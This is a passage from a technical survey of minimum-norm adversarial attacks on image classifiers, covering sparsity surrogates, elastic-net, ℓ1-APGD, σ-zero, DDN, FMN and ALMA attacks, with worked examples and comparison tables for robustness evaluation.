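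*Lower bounds on the performance of polynomial-time algorithms for sparse linear regression* (2014) uses a close relative of this problem, exact 3-set cover, to prove that finding sparse solutions of linear equations is NP-hard. According to *On the Computational Intractability of Exact and Approximate Dictionary Learning* (2014), it is also NP-hard to guarantee a solution within a factor of (1 − α) ln n of the sparsest one, for any α between 0 and 1, where n is the size of the problem (ln n is about 8 for n = 3,072). These are worst-case results, so an attack may still find the true minimum on a particular image.

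### Why the sum of absolute changes favours zeros

The ℓ1 size is the usual first replacement for the count. Suppose an attacker has to close a logit gap of 1 and can change two pixels. Each unit of change closes the gap by 2 in the first pixel and by 1 in the second. Minimising the ℓ1 size changes only the first pixel, giving δ = (0.5, 0), while minimising the ℓ2 size changes both, giving δ = (0.4, 0.2).

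The difference comes from the slopes of the penalties. A penalty of λ|δ_i| has a slope of size λ however small the change is, so a pixel stays unchanged unless the slope of the attack loss is steeper than λ. A squared penalty has the slope 2δ_i, which is zero when the pixel is unchanged, so even a very small slope in the attack loss changes the pixel a little.

Ordinary gradient descent still rarely reaches exact zeros under an ℓ1 penalty, because its steps jump back and forth across zero. The standard remedy is to take a gradient step on the rest of the objective and then correct the result. If the step leads to a change v, the corrected change u minimises

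½(u − v)² + λ|u|

For a positive u, the derivative is u − v + λ, which is zero at u = v − λ. This works only if v is greater than λ. The negative case is the mirror image, and if v lies between −λ and λ the minimum is at zero. The solution is

u = sign(v) · max(|v| − λ, 0)

This operation, called shrinkage or soft thresholding, moves every change towards zero by λ and sets those with magnitude below λ to exactly zero. With λ = 0.05, it turns (0.30, −0.12, 0.04, −0.02) into (0.25, −0.07, 0, 0).

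### The elastic-net attack

Chen, Sharma and colleagues (2017), in *EAD*, built a targeted attack on this step. Its objective is

minimise c · L_κ(x + δ) + β‖δ‖₁ + ‖δ‖₂²
subject to x + δ ∈ [0, 1]^d

L_κ is the clipped margin with confidence requirement κ. The two size terms together form an elastic net, a penalty that statisticians use to select variables. Setting β = 0 gives the objective of Carlini and Wagner's ℓ2 attack.

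Each iteration takes a gradient step on the first and last terms, shrinks every change by β and clips the pixels to the valid range. The attack runs 1,000 iterations, with momentum, for each of nine values of c. Many of the points it passes through are adversarial, so it uses a decision rule to choose among them. The elastic-net rule keeps the one with the smallest β‖δ‖₁ + ‖δ‖₂², and the ℓ1 rule keeps the one with the smallest ‖δ‖₁.

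The table gives mean sizes for random targets with β = 0.001. All three attacks succeeded every time.

| Data and measure | Carlini and Wagner's ℓ2 attack | EAD, elastic-net rule | EAD, ℓ1 rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ℓ1 | 22.46 | 17.40 | 14.11 |
| MNIST, ℓ2 | 1.97 | 2.00 | 2.21 |
| MNIST, ℓ∞ | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.77 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ1 | 13.62 | 8.18 | 6.07 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 0.39 | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.17 |
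| ImageNet, ℓ1 | 232.2 | 69.5 | 40.9 |
| ImageNet, ℓ2 | 0.71 | 1.56 | 1.60 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ | 0.03 | 0.24 | 0.29 |

On ImageNet, the ℓ1 rule cut the total change by 82%, but the largest single change grew about tenfold. A larger β usually lowers the ℓ1 size, although on CIFAR-10 a β of 0.05 could raise it by shrinking too much. The ℓ1 penalty also improved transfer. With κ = 50, nearly 99% of the examples built on an undefended MNIST network fooled a distilled one. The ℓ2 attack reached at most 88% in this test, although Carlini and Wagner had reported 100% for it.

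The published values of β understate the strength of EAD's ℓ1 penalty. Standard shrinkage uses the step size times β as its threshold, but EAD uses β itself, so its updates settle where the slope of the other terms equals β divided by the step size. With the initial step size of 0.01, the penalty is therefore 100 times as strong as in the stated objective, and it grows stronger as the step size decays.

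This casts doubt on one of the paper's conclusions. Carlini and Wagner keep pixels in range by writing each as (1 + tanh w)/2 and searching over w. Chen and colleagues added the ℓ1 penalty to that version and found that raising β from 0 to 0.01 hardly changed the ℓ1 size on MNIST (22.46 to 22.27), while the same change in EAD reduced it from 22.63 to 13.56. They attribute the difference to the tanh substitution. But β kept its stated strength in the tanh version. At β = 0.01 the ℓ1 term was therefore only about 0.2, against about 4 for the squared ℓ2 term, so it would have had little effect under any method.

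A small ℓ1 norm also doesn't guarantee that few colour values change. When Cinà and colleagues ran EAD on four robust CIFAR-10 models, it changed a median of 90, 360, 800 and 768 colour values. Their own attack, σ-zero, which minimises a smooth approximation of this count, changed a median of 11, 15, 32 and 20. EAD's two highest medians came from the models trained to resist ℓ1 perturbations.

### How the valid pixel range changes the argument

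Fixed-budget attacks use ℓ1 as a limit instead of a penalty. A common ℓ1 budget for CIFAR-10 is 12, and no pixel value can change by more than 1, so an attack must change at least 12 values to spend the whole budget. The textbook best step for a linear loss, which spends the whole budget on the one entry with the largest gradient, is therefore impossible at this budget.

Croce and Hein (2021), in *Mind the Box*, worked out the best step when pixel values must stay between 0 and 1. The attacker ranks the values by the size of their gradients, moves each in turn as far as the range allows, and stops when the budget runs out. For example, with values (0.7, 0.4, 0.9, 0.5), a loss gradient of (−4, 3, −2, 1) and a budget of 1, the first value can rise by 0.3, the second can fall by 0.4 and the third can rise by 0.1, which leaves 0.2 for lowering the fourth. To first order, this lowers the loss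 by 2.8. Using the whole budget on the first value and then clipping it to 1 would lower the loss by only 1.2.

A random pixel value can move half a unit on average in a given direction, so a budget of ε should cover changes to about 2ε values. Croce and Hein prove that, for uniformly random pixels, the expected number of changed values is at least (⌊3ε⌋ + 1)/2, and they calculate that the expected number exceeds 2ε for a reasonable range of budgets. For ε = 12, it is more than 24 values instead of one.

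The valid range also affects the projection that follows each step. Earlier attacks first projected onto the ℓ1 limit and then clipped the pixels, which can leave much of the budget unused. Suppose the original values are 0.9 and 0.5, the proposed changes are 0.6 and 0.4, and the budget is 0.4. Projecting onto the ℓ1 limit shrinks both changes by 0.3, to 0.3 and 0.1. Clipping then cuts the first to 0.1, so the attack uses only half its budget. The exact projection chooses the shrinkage so that the total meets the budget after clipping. Here it shrinks both changes by 0.1, and clipping leaves 0.1 and 0.3, which use the full 0.4. Computing it takes about as long as projecting onto the ℓ1 limit alone, and it improved nearly every attack tested.

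Their attack, ℓ1-APGD, combines this projection with steps whose sparsity changes during the attack. Updating only 2ε values at a time would be too slow, so the first steps change a fifth of all values, or about 614 on CIFAR-10. At regular checkpoints, the attack sets the number of values to change per step to two thirds of the number changed in the best perturbation so far. If the number per step has stopped falling, the attack also reduces the step size. Otherwise, it returns to the largest step size and restarts from the best point. By the end, the steps typically changed around 2ε values, although the method doesn't enforce that number.

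A stronger variant spends 30% of its iterations with a budget of 3ε, 30% with 2ε and the rest with ε. The best points tend to lie on the edges of the allowed set, and a search confined to that set is slow to find them. The larger budgets let the search approach them from outside.

### An ℓ1 limit does not force few changes

Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do $\ell_1$ Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, gave ℓ1-APGD and two other ℓ1 attacks an extra limit on the change to any single value. Across 18 combinations of attack, undefended model and dataset, limits of 32/255 or less preserved a median of 97% of the attack's original success. The median of their measure of spread, ‖δ‖₁²/‖δ‖₂², which equals k when k values change by the same amount, nearly tripled.

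In the most extreme case, ℓ1-APGD attacked a CIFAR-100 network with no value allowed to change by more than 2/255. Using the whole ℓ1 budget of 4 then requires changing at least 510 of the 3,072 values. The attack succeeded on 98.3% of images, compared with 97.4% without the extra limit. The limit only removes options, so the original search must have missed some adversarial examples. Because ℓ1 attacks can succeed with small changes spread over many values, a model's robustness to them does not measure its robustness to attacks on a few pixels.

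The attack has to apply the extra limit during the search. Clipping a finished perturbation to the same limit gave success rates up to 88 percentage points lower, because the attack could not make up for the clipped change elsewhere.

An ℓp norm with p close to 1 might be a better surrogate for the pixel count than ℓ1. Duhme, Eilers and Jiang (2026), in *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary $\ell_p$ Norms in Adversarial Attacks*, varied p from 1 to 2 on nine architectures and four datasets. For each p they chose the budget that cut accuracy to a third of its normal value, so that all the attacks were equally effective. Sparsity peaked near p = 1.3, not at p = 1.

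Part of the reason is how they measured sparsity. They used the Gini index and the Hoyer measure, which show how unevenly the total change is distributed and are barely affected by tiny changes. If the pixel range doesn't constrain the step, the best step for a linear loss under an ℓp limit changes each value in proportion to the size of its gradient raised to the power 1/(p − 1). A value with half the largest gradient gets half the largest change at p = 2 and 10% of it at p = 1.3. The perturbation is very uneven at p = 1.3, but every value with a non-zero gradient still changes.

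The choice of algorithm also affected the results. Duhme and colleagues used ℓ1-APGD at p = 1 and Auto-Frank-Wolfe for every larger p. The results changed sharply between p = 1 and p = 1.01, although the two limits are almost the same. On most models, ℓ1-APGD changed more pixels than Auto-Frank-Wolfe did at p = 1.01. (One sentence in the paper states the reverse, but the paper's counts and discussion support this order.) Duhme and colleagues attribute the peak at p = 1.3 mainly to the difference between the algorithms, so the result is weak evidence that p = 1.3 is a sparser norm than ℓ1.

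### A smooth count

The ℓ1 size penalises a large change more than a small one, but the count treats them equally. Cinà and colleagues use a smooth function that comes closer to this behaviour:

Σ_i δ_i² / (δ_i² + σ)

Each term is 0 when the change is 0 and approaches 1 when δ_i² is much larger than σ. For δ = (0.5, 0.02, 0.02, 0.02, 0) and σ = 0.001, the large change contributes 0.996 and each of the three small ones contributes 0.286, so the smooth count is 1.85, while the true count is 4.

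The slope of each term is 2δ_iσ/(δ_i² + σ)². Its magnitude is largest at |δ_i| = √(σ/3), where the term equals 1/4, and falls towards zero on either side.

| Change | Contribution, σ = 0.001 | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 2.0 |
| 0.0183 | 0.25 | 20.5 |
| 0.02 | 0.29 | 20.4 |
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 1.7 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.016 |

Because the smooth count is flat at large changes, it pushes each 0.02 towards zero over a thousand times harder than it pushes the 0.5, so the attack can keep a few large changes while it removes small ones. The ℓ1 size would push all four changes equally.

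Because the smooth count is flat near zero, the gradient pushing a change towards zero weakens just as the change is about to disappear. The smallest change that an image file can store, 1/255, adds only 0.015 to the count. An attack could change all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by that amount and have a smooth count of 47.

A smaller σ makes the count more accurate but narrows the range in which it has a useful slope. With σ = 0.00001, the example's smooth count rises to 3.93, but the slope at 0.02 falls from 20.4 to 2.4.

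A smooth count therefore needs a separate step that sets small changes to zero. On two CIFAR-10 models, Cinà and colleagues found that the smooth count alone left between 3,004 and 3,070 of the 3,072 values changed. The full σ-zero attack, which zeroes every change below an adjustable threshold, changed a median of 32 values on one model and 20 on the other. The choice of σ hardly affects the full attack. For σ between 10⁻⁷ and 0.1, the median count stayed between 12 and 14 on one CIFAR-10 model and between 5 and 7 on an ImageNet model.

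Heshmati and colleagues use a Gaussian version, Σ_i (1 − exp(−δ_i²/(2σ²))), where σ is now a distance on the pixel scale. They start with a large σ, which makes the function behave like the squared ℓ2 size, and reduce σ in stages. The function is convex while σ is at least as large as the biggest change, so the sparsity term has no false minima at the start, although the network's loss may still have them. For single colour values, σ starts at 1 and halves nine times, to 0.002. Rounding to whole colour levels then removes every change smaller than half a level, also about 0.002.

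### Separating which pixels from how much

Another approach writes the perturbation as a product:

δ_i = m_i r_i

The mask m_i is 1 if the attack changes entry i and 0 if it doesn't, and r_i is the size of the change. The sum of the mask entries is the exact number of changed entries, and penalising it doesn't discourage large changes. He and colleagues chose this form for their generator network because an ℓ1 penalty on δ itself tends to leave many values close to zero, and rounding those values to zero can destroy the attack.

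A mask of zeros and ones has no useful gradient, so attacks let m_i take values in between. If |r_i| is at most ε, the smallest m_i that allows a change of δ_i is |δ_i|/ε. The smallest possible mask penalty is then ‖δ‖₁/ε, so relaxing the mask alone only reproduces the ℓ1 penalty. Any benefit of the relaxed mask has to come from pushing its entries towards 0 or 1.

During training, He and colleagues round randomly chosen mask entries to 0 or 1 and block the gradient through them, while the other entries keep their values and pass the gradient on. An extra loss penalises the distance between the unrounded and rounded masks. After training, the generator rounds every entry.

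Li, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *AutoAdversary*, use a sigmoid, a smooth S-shaped function from 0 to 1. A small neural network, the encoder, reads the current perturbation and produces a number h_i for each colour value, and the mask is

m_i = 1 / (1 + exp(−αh_i))

As α rises from 0.1 to 100 during a CIFAR-10 attack, the mask goes from nearly uniform to nearly binary. Starting with a large α would fix the choice of pixels immediately, in effect at random.

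They tested the parts separately on CIFAR-10, with random targets and no change larger than 8/255.

| Method | Success | Mean number of values changed |
|---|---|---|
| No sparsity term | 100% | 3,032 |
| Random choice of values | 23.4% | 983 |
| ℓ1 penalty on δ | 96.2% | 2,435 |
| ℓ1 penalty on the mask, no encoder | 91.8% | 463 |
| ℓ1 penalty on the mask, with encoder | 100% | 320 |

The third row is a poor test of ℓ1 methods in general. The attack updates δ with sign steps and has no shrinkage step, so it cannot set small changes to exactly zero. When the attack computes the mask directly from δ, as in the fourth row, the sigmoid gives negative changes a mask value near 0, so the attack can only brighten pixels. The encoder removes this restriction, but on CIFAR-10 the attack has to train the encoder's 9.4 million weights from scratch for every image.

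Sparse-PGD also optimises a continuous mask alongside the pixel values. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* calls it the strongest white-box attack for a fixed pixel budget.

### Counting pixels, patches and regions

The surrogates so far treat each colour value separately. To count whole pixels, the attack has to treat a pixel's three values as one group. A mask can do this by using one entry per pixel, as in the generator of He and colleagues. The ℓ1 approach can sum the groups' ℓ2 norms. The shrinkage step then multiplies each group δ_g by max(1 − λ/‖δ_g‖₂, 0), so that all its values reach zero together.

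Heshmati and colleagues group their smooth count in a similar way:

Σ_g (1 − exp(−Σ_{i∈g} δ_i² / (2σ²)))

Each group adds at most 1 to the count, however many of its values change. Suppose a pixel's three colour values change by (0.5, 0.02, 0) and σ is 0.02. Counting the values separately gives 1.39, and the slope with respect to the 0.02 change is 30, which pushes that change towards zero. Counting the pixel as one group gives 1, and the same slope is practically zero. So once an attack has changed one colour of a pixel, it can change the other two with almost no increase in the count.

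A group can also be a square patch. If the patches form a fixed grid, a small changed region that crosses a grid line counts as two or more patches. Overlapping windows avoid this. With 4 × 4 pixel windows placed at every position, a changed pixel away from the border touches 16 windows. Sixteen scattered pixels can touch 256 windows, but a solid 4 × 4 block touches only 49, so the penalty favours compact regions. The computation grows with the square of the ratio of window width to spacing, so the ImageNet experiments use 16 × 16 windows placed two pixels apart.

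The table compares the three versions, all of which succeeded on every image.

| Network and goal | Single values: pixels / values changed | Whole pixels: pixels / values changed | Windows: pixels changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small CNN, CIFAR-10, untargeted | 10 / 14 | 6 / 18 | 15 |
| Small CNN, CIFAR-10, least likely | 25 / 35 | 16 / 47 | 52 |
| ResNet-152, ImageNet, untargeted | 131 / 141 | 98 / 256 | 666 |
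| ResNet-152, ImageNet, least likely | 596 / 691 | 396 / 1,160 | 1,957 |
| ViT-S/16, ImageNet, untargeted | 283 / 371 | 211 / 605 | 860 |
| ViT-S/16, ImageNet, least likely | 705 / 899 | 501 / 1,475 | 2,644 |

Each version does best on the measure it minimises. In the first row, the pixel version changes all three colours of every pixel it touches, so it needs fewer pixels but more colour values. An evaluator who limits the number of changed pixels but minimises colour values would report 10 pixels when 6 are enough, and so overstate the model's robustness.

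Counting in the same unit as the limit doesn't guarantee the smallest count. In the untargeted test on the vision transformer ViT-S/16, GSA-SCAD, an older attack that counts single values with a different surrogate, changed 142 pixels, compared with 211 for the pixel version, although it failed on 0.1% of the images.

The window version changes more pixels in exchange for keeping them closer together. On ResNet-152, its untargeted perturbations changed more pixels than those of GSE, a competing attack that also groups its changes (666 against 558), but touched fewer 8 × 8 windows (998 against 1,392). It therefore suits an evaluator studying damage to one area, such as a sticker or a stain, better than one studying isolated faulty pixels.

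## Combining the terms and minimising the whole

The attacker has to reduce both the misclassification loss and a size term, or a surrogate for the pixel count. These aims conflict because a larger perturbation usually makes the wrong answer easier to reach. An attack can add the two terms with a fixed weight, limit one and minimise the other, or change the balance between them as it runs.

### A weighted sum

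The penalty form is

minimise ‖δ‖ + c · L(x + δ)
subject to x + δ ∈ [0, 1]^d

Here ‖δ‖ stands for any measure of size, including a squared ℓ2 size or a smooth count. The usual procedure is:

1. Pick a small c and minimise the sum by gradient descent.
2. If the result is not adversarial, raise c and try again until an attack succeeds.
3. Bisect between the largest c that failed and the smallest that succeeded.
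4. Return the smallest successful perturbation from all the runs.

Suppose the attacker can change one pixel value by δ and minimises δ² + c·max(1 − 2δ, 0), where δ² is the size term, max(1 − 2δ, 0) is the attack loss and c is the weight on that loss. The attack succeeds at δ = 0.5. If c is below 0.5, the sum is smallest at δ = c, so with c = 0.3 the attack stops at δ = 0.3, short of the boundary. If c is 0.5 or more, the minimum is at δ = 0.5, however large c is.

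On a real network, too large a c does harm because gradient descent reaches the minimum in steps. The first steps reduce only the attack loss, so they move the image towards whichever part of the decision boundary is easiest to reach, and the size term may never bring it back to the nearest part. Carlini and Wagner varied c from 0.01 to 100 on MNIST, using the logit margin. The attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1, and above 1 it always succeeded but with larger perturbations.

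They therefore recommend the smallest c for which the attack succeeds. In 70% of cases, the result was within 5% of the one found with the best c, and in 98% of cases it was within 30%. These figures compare only results from different values of c, so they don't measure how far the attack was from the true minimum.

Searching over 20 values of c with 10,000 steps each takes 200,000 gradient steps for one image and one target. Much of this is a safety margin, since in 92% of runs Adam came within 5% of its final result in the first 1,000 steps.

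An evaluator has to search for c separately for each image, because the best value varies widely. Rony, Hafemann and colleagues (2018), in *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, found that the best c for MNIST images ranged from 2⁻¹¹ to 2⁵, and that adversarially trained models often needed higher values. Nine bisections on a logarithmic scale would locate c within that range to about 2%, so most of the computation goes into the full minimisation at each value. Cutting the minimisation short weakens the attack. With 100 steps in total, Carlini and Wagner's attack reached the hardest target class for only 31.7% of MNIST images when it used a single c, and for 69.9% when it tried four values with 25 steps each.

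A value of c is also meaningful only for a particular network and form of the loss. If a network's logits grow tenfold, so does the margin loss, and c has to shrink to a tenth to keep the same balance. Papers also differ on which term c multiplies. Szegedy and colleagues multiplied the perturbation size by c and wrote that they searched for the smallest c that succeeds, but in that form the largest c that still succeeds should give the smallest perturbation.

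The penalty form's main advantage is that it works with almost any size term that has a gradient. The ℓ∞ size is an exception, because its gradient acts only on the largest change. If two changes are 0.50 and 0.49, a step shrinks the first and lets the second grow, and the next step does the reverse. Carlini and Wagner avoid this by penalising the part of every change that exceeds a threshold τ. They start at τ = 1 and multiply it by 0.9 whenever all the changes are below it. Reaching 0.013, their average ℓ∞ size for a random CIFAR-10 target, takes about 41 reductions.

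### Does a suitable weight always exist?

Carlini and Wagner state that the penalty form is equivalent to the constrained problem, in the sense that some c gives both the same optimal solution. This is not true of weighted sums in general. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, give a counterexample with a single variable x between 0 and π/2:

minimise cos x subject to sin x ≤ 0.5

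Suppose we minimise cos x for x between 0 and π/2, with sin x limited to at most 1/2. (The limit could be any number between 0 and 1.) The solution is x = π/6, where the objective is 0.866. No value of c makes the weighted sum cos x + c sin x smallest there, because the sum curves downwards over the whole interval and its minimum is always at one of the ends. If c is below 1, the minimum is at π/2, where sin x = 1 breaks the limit. If c is above 1, it is at 0, where sin x is far below the limit and the objective is 1.

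The failure occurs because the penalty keeps decreasing with sin x even after the limit is met. If the penalty is max(sin x − 0.5, 0) instead, the minimum is at π/6 for every c above 1.73. Ramirez and colleagues exempt such penalties, which are zero unless the limit is exceeded, from their criticism.

Carlini and Wagner's clipped margin is a penalty of this kind, and their claim can be defended for it. Suppose there is a constant K such that every image whose clipped loss is v above the minimum lies within Kv of a successful image. Moving to that successful image adds at most Kv to ‖δ‖ and removes a penalty of cv. If c is larger than K, moving there lowers the total, so an unsuccessful image can't be the minimum. Such a K exists if at least one image is successful and the network's logits are piecewise linear in the input, as they are with ReLU activations.

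The argument fails if the loss flattens as it reaches zero. For example, if the size term is δ² and the loss is (1 − δ)², the minimum of δ² + c(1 − δ)² is at δ = c/(1 + c). This is 0.9 for c = 9 and 0.99 for c = 99, but it never reaches 1, where the loss is zero. The argument also doesn't cover cross-entropy or an unclipped margin, which keep falling as confidence rises after the attack has succeeded. Even with the clipped margin, the equivalence applies to the exact minimum of the sum, and gradient descent on a network may miss that minimum at every c.

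### A fixed limit with projection

A fixed-budget attack needs no c, because it enforces the size limit directly. Projected gradient descent works as follows:

1. Start at the original image or at a random point within the limit.
2. Take a step of length η against the gradient of the attack loss. Under an ℓ∞ limit, move every value by η according to the gradient's sign.
3. Project the result onto the allowed set.
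4. Repeat for a set number of steps and keep the best point.

If we ignore the pixel range, the projection is simple for most limits. Under an ℓ∞ limit of ε, it clips each change to between −ε and ε. Under an ℓ2 limit of ε, it multiplies any perturbation δ with a norm above ε by ε/‖δ‖₂. If at most k values may change, it keeps the k changes largest in magnitude and sets the rest to zero.

The pixel range also complicates the ℓ2 case. With the pixel values (0.9 and 0.5) and proposed changes (0.6 and 0.4) from the ℓ1 example and an ℓ2 limit of 0.4, scaling and then clipping gives changes of 0.10 and 0.22, whose ℓ2 size is only 0.24. Clipping and then scaling gives 0.097 and 0.388, which reach the limit and nearly match the exact projection, 0.100 and 0.387. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (Liang, Liang and colleagues, 2023) points out that clipping and then scaling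 guarantees a valid point, though not necessarily the nearest one. For less common measures of size, the projection often has no formula.

The step length η matters a great deal. Croce and Hein found that with a fixed η the loss stops improving after a few iterations, unless η is extremely small, which doesn't give better results either. Their Auto-PGD starts with η = 2ε and decides at checkpoints whether to halve it. In a run of 100 steps, the checkpoints fall after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. Auto-PGD halves η if either of these conditions holds:

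- fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint improved the loss
- η stayed the same at the last checkpoint, and the best loss has not improved since then

Between steps 22 and 41, for instance, η stays the same only if at least 15 of the 19 steps improve the loss. After each halving of η, the search restarts from the best point so far. Every update also includes momentum, with a weight of 0.75 on the new step and 0.25 on the previous move.

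Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with the best of six ordinary versions of PGD on 43 models. Auto-PGD was stronger on 32 models with cross-entropy, 37 with the logit margin and 35 with the DLR loss. The exceptions were mainly defences that distort gradients, where a constant step of 2ε worked best. Auto-PGD's checkpoints depend on the planned number of steps, so the first 100 steps of a 1,000-step run differ from a 100-step run. The longer run explores for longer and improves more slowly at first.

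AutoAttack's default of 100 steps may be too few. Liang and colleagues ran Auto-PGD for 500 steps on 88 CIFAR-10 images and 1,000 steps on 85 ImageNet images. The step with the best loss varied widely from image to image and often came after the default limit. Stopping at the default doesn't necessarily change the robust accuracy, since the loss can keep improving long after the image is misclassified. It matters more for an evaluator who wants the most confident error. As an alternative, Liang and colleagues propose a general-purpose solver that measures how far the result violates the constraints and how close it is to a stationary point, so the user can see whether a run ended too early.

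### A radius that follows success and failure

A fixed-budget attack has to run again for every ε. The decoupled direction and norm attack (DDN) of Rony and colleagues instead changes the radius at every step:

1. Start at the original image with a radius of 1.
2. Divide the gradient of the cross-entropy by its ℓ2 length, and take a step of length α in the direction that favours the attack.
3. If the current image is adversarial, multiply the radius by 0.95. If not, multiply it by 1.05.
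4. Rescale the perturbation so that its ℓ2 size equals the radius, clip the pixels and round them to whole colour levels.
5. Repeat, and return the smallest successful perturbation.

Near the boundary, the radius alternately grows and shrinks. One increase and one decrease multiply it by 1.05 × 0.95 = 0.9975, so it slowly shrinks overall. The factor 0.95 is based on the smallest possible change to an image, which is one colour level in one value. A hundred reductions take the radius from 1 to about 0.006, or one and a half colour levels, which rounds to a single level.

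The gradient grows on the way to the boundary, which makes a fixed c work badly. Normalising the gradient avoids this problem by giving every step the length α. Neither normalisation nor sign steps help when the gradient has rounded to zero.

But steps of constant length never settle. If the radius is 0.15 and α is 1, the latest gradient almost entirely determines the direction of the perturbation. DDN therefore reduces α from 1 to 0.01 along a cosine curve:

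α_k = α_K + ½(α₀ − α_K)(1 + cos(πk/K))

In a run of K = 100 steps, α is 0.86 after 25 steps, 0.51 after 50 and 0.16 after 75. Early steps can change direction quickly, and late steps combine information from many gradients.

DDN needs far fewer gradients than Carlini and Wagner's attack. On MNIST, DDN needed 100 gradients to get within 5% of the mean ℓ2 size that Carlini and Wagner's attack reached with 54,007. On ImageNet, DDN reached a mean ℓ2 size of 0.375 with 300 gradients, while Carlini and Wagner's attack reached 0.469 with 21,309. Both attacks succeeded on every image.

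DDN works only for the ℓ2 norm. *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (Pintor, Brendel and colleagues, 2021) extends the idea to ℓ0, ℓ1 and ℓ∞ with an attack called FMN. DDN always rescales the perturbation to the full radius, which hinders the search under sparse norms. FMN projects the perturbation only if it exceeds that radius. It also uses the logit margin instead of cross-entropy.

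Until FMN finds its first adversarial example, it sets the radius from the kind of linear distance estimate that MALT uses to rank target classes:

ε = ‖δ‖_p + L / ‖∇L‖_q

Here q is the index of the dual norm, which is ℓ∞ for ℓ1, ℓ1 for ℓ∞, and ℓ2 for ℓ2. If the margin is 2 and the gradient's dual norm is 4, the new radius is 0.5 larger than the norm of the current perturbation. After the first success, FMN shrinks and grows the radius by a percentage, as DDN does, but this percentage falls along a cosine curve, which dampens the oscillation. A later version, *HO-FMN* (2024), starts with no limit on the radius so that the first steps can explore freely.

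FMN usually came within 10% of its final result in fewer than 100 steps on CIFAR-10, although some MNIST models needed several hundred. It was less sensitive to its settings than most of the attacks it was compared with. On a CIFAR-10 model trained for ℓ∞ robustness, FMN and an older boundary-following attack both changed a median of 8 colour values when Pintor and colleagues tuned the settings for each image. With one setting for all images, the median was 11 for FMN and 28 for the older attack.

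### A weight that changes during the run

The radius methods need a projection, or at least a way to rescale the perturbation. For size terms without one, an attack can keep the penalty form and adjust the weight at every step. Rony, Granger and colleagues (2020), in *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks*, do this with an attack called ALMA. It minimises

‖δ‖ + P(L, ρ, μ)

where ‖δ‖ can be any differentiable distance and L is the DLR, which keeps the balance independent of the scale of the logits. The function P replaces c · L. Its slope is μ at the decision boundary, rises as the attack falls further short, and fades towards zero once the attack has succeeded:

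slope of P = μ + 2μρL + ½ρ²L² if L ≥ 0
slope of P = μ / (1 − ρL)² if L < 0

At each step, ALMA moves μ towards the current slope. Suppose μ and ρ are both 1. The slope is 2.125 if the attack is failing with L = 0.5, and 0.444 if it is succeeding with L = −0.5. In a run of 1,000 steps, ALMA sets the new μ to 90% of the old μ plus 10% of the slope, so μ rises to 1.11 for the failing attack and falls to 0.94 for the succeeding one.

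Without this averaging, μ jumps to high values and the loss term dominates. For one MNIST image, the final ℓ2 size was 2.13 without averaging and 1.71 with it. The second parameter, ρ, controls how sharply P curves. Every ten steps, ALMA multiplies ρ by 1.2 if it has found no adversarial example and the loss has not fallen by at least 5%. The step size stays constant until ALMA finds an adversarial example, then decays to a hundredth of its initial value.

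The curvature of P also helps with the problem in the cosine example. A straight penalty with a changing weight could send the search back and forth between the two ends of the interval, whereas a sufficiently curved one creates a minimum between them. Ramirez and colleagues instead solved the example by damping the changes in the weight. On a separate training problem, they found that an adjustable weight met the required level over a wide range of update speeds, while none of the fixed weights they tried met it.

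The table compares ALMA with the other approaches for untargeted ℓ2 attacks. Each value is a geometric mean over three models, and every attack succeeded on more than 99% of images.

| Attack | CIFAR-10: median size | CIFAR-10: gradients | ImageNet: median size | ImageNet: gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner, nine values of c | 0.40 | 78,079 | 0.57 | 67,476 |
| DDN | 0.42 | 1,000 | 0.50 | 1,000 |
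| FMN | 0.40 | 1,000 | 0.36 | 1,000 |
| ALMA | 0.38 | 1,000 | 0.35 | 1,000 |
| Auto-PGD (targeted DLR), searching over ε | 0.38 | 5,321 | 0.34 | 6,068 |

Carlini and Wagner's attack had the same medians with a tenth as many steps for each c, so a shortage of steps doesn't explain the gap on ImageNet. The attack succeeded only 3% of the time on one robust MNIST model.

ALMA did less well with the ℓ1 size. Its median on ImageNet was 12.10, compared with 7.58 for FMN, although FMN failed on 6% of images and ALMA on none. ALMA follows the gradient of the ℓ1 size without a shrinkage step, which may be why it leaves many small changes in place.

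*PDPGD* (Matyasko and Chau, 2021) combines an adjustable weight with such a step. It treats the attack as a game between two players. The first chooses the perturbation δ that minimises λ₁‖δ‖ + λ₂L, where L is a smooth version of the margin loss. The second sets the weights, which sum to 1, raising λ₂ while the classifier is still right and lowering it once the classifier is wrong. The weights therefore depend on the classifier's actual prediction, and the smooth loss only guides the perturbation. The second player updates the weights by multiplication rather than addition, which keeps them positive.

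When the size term has no useful gradient, each iteration takes a gradient step on the loss alone and then applies a correction that depends on the norm. The correction is soft thresholding for ℓ1 and hard thresholding for the count of changed values. Hard thresholding sets every change smaller in magnitude than √(2λ) to zero and leaves the others as they are. With λ = 0.005, the threshold is 0.1, and (0.30, −0.12, 0.04, −0.02) becomes (0.30, −0.12, 0, 0). If the size term counts changed pixels instead, the attack compares the largest of a pixel's three changes with the threshold and keeps or removes all three together.

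### Keeping the pixels valid

All these attacks also have to keep every pixel value between 0 and 1. Carlini and Wagner compared three ways to do it:

- **Clipping after each step** moves any value outside the range to the nearest end. It can upset optimisers with momentum, because the input changes in a way that the optimiser didn't plan.
- **Clipping inside the loss** lets the stored values leave the range and clips them only when computing the loss. A value far outside the range then has a zero gradient, so the attack can't tell that moving it back would help.
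- **A change of variable** is the tanh substitution described earlier, (1 + tanh w)/2, which gives a valid pixel for any w.

With the clipped logit margin on MNIST, all three succeeded every time but needed different mean ℓ2 sizes:

| Method | Easiest target | Random target | Hardest target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clipping after each step | 1.95 | 3.41 | 5.89 |
| Clipping inside the loss | 2.18 | 4.11 | 7.50 |
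| Change of variable | 1.94 | 3.47 | 6.03 |

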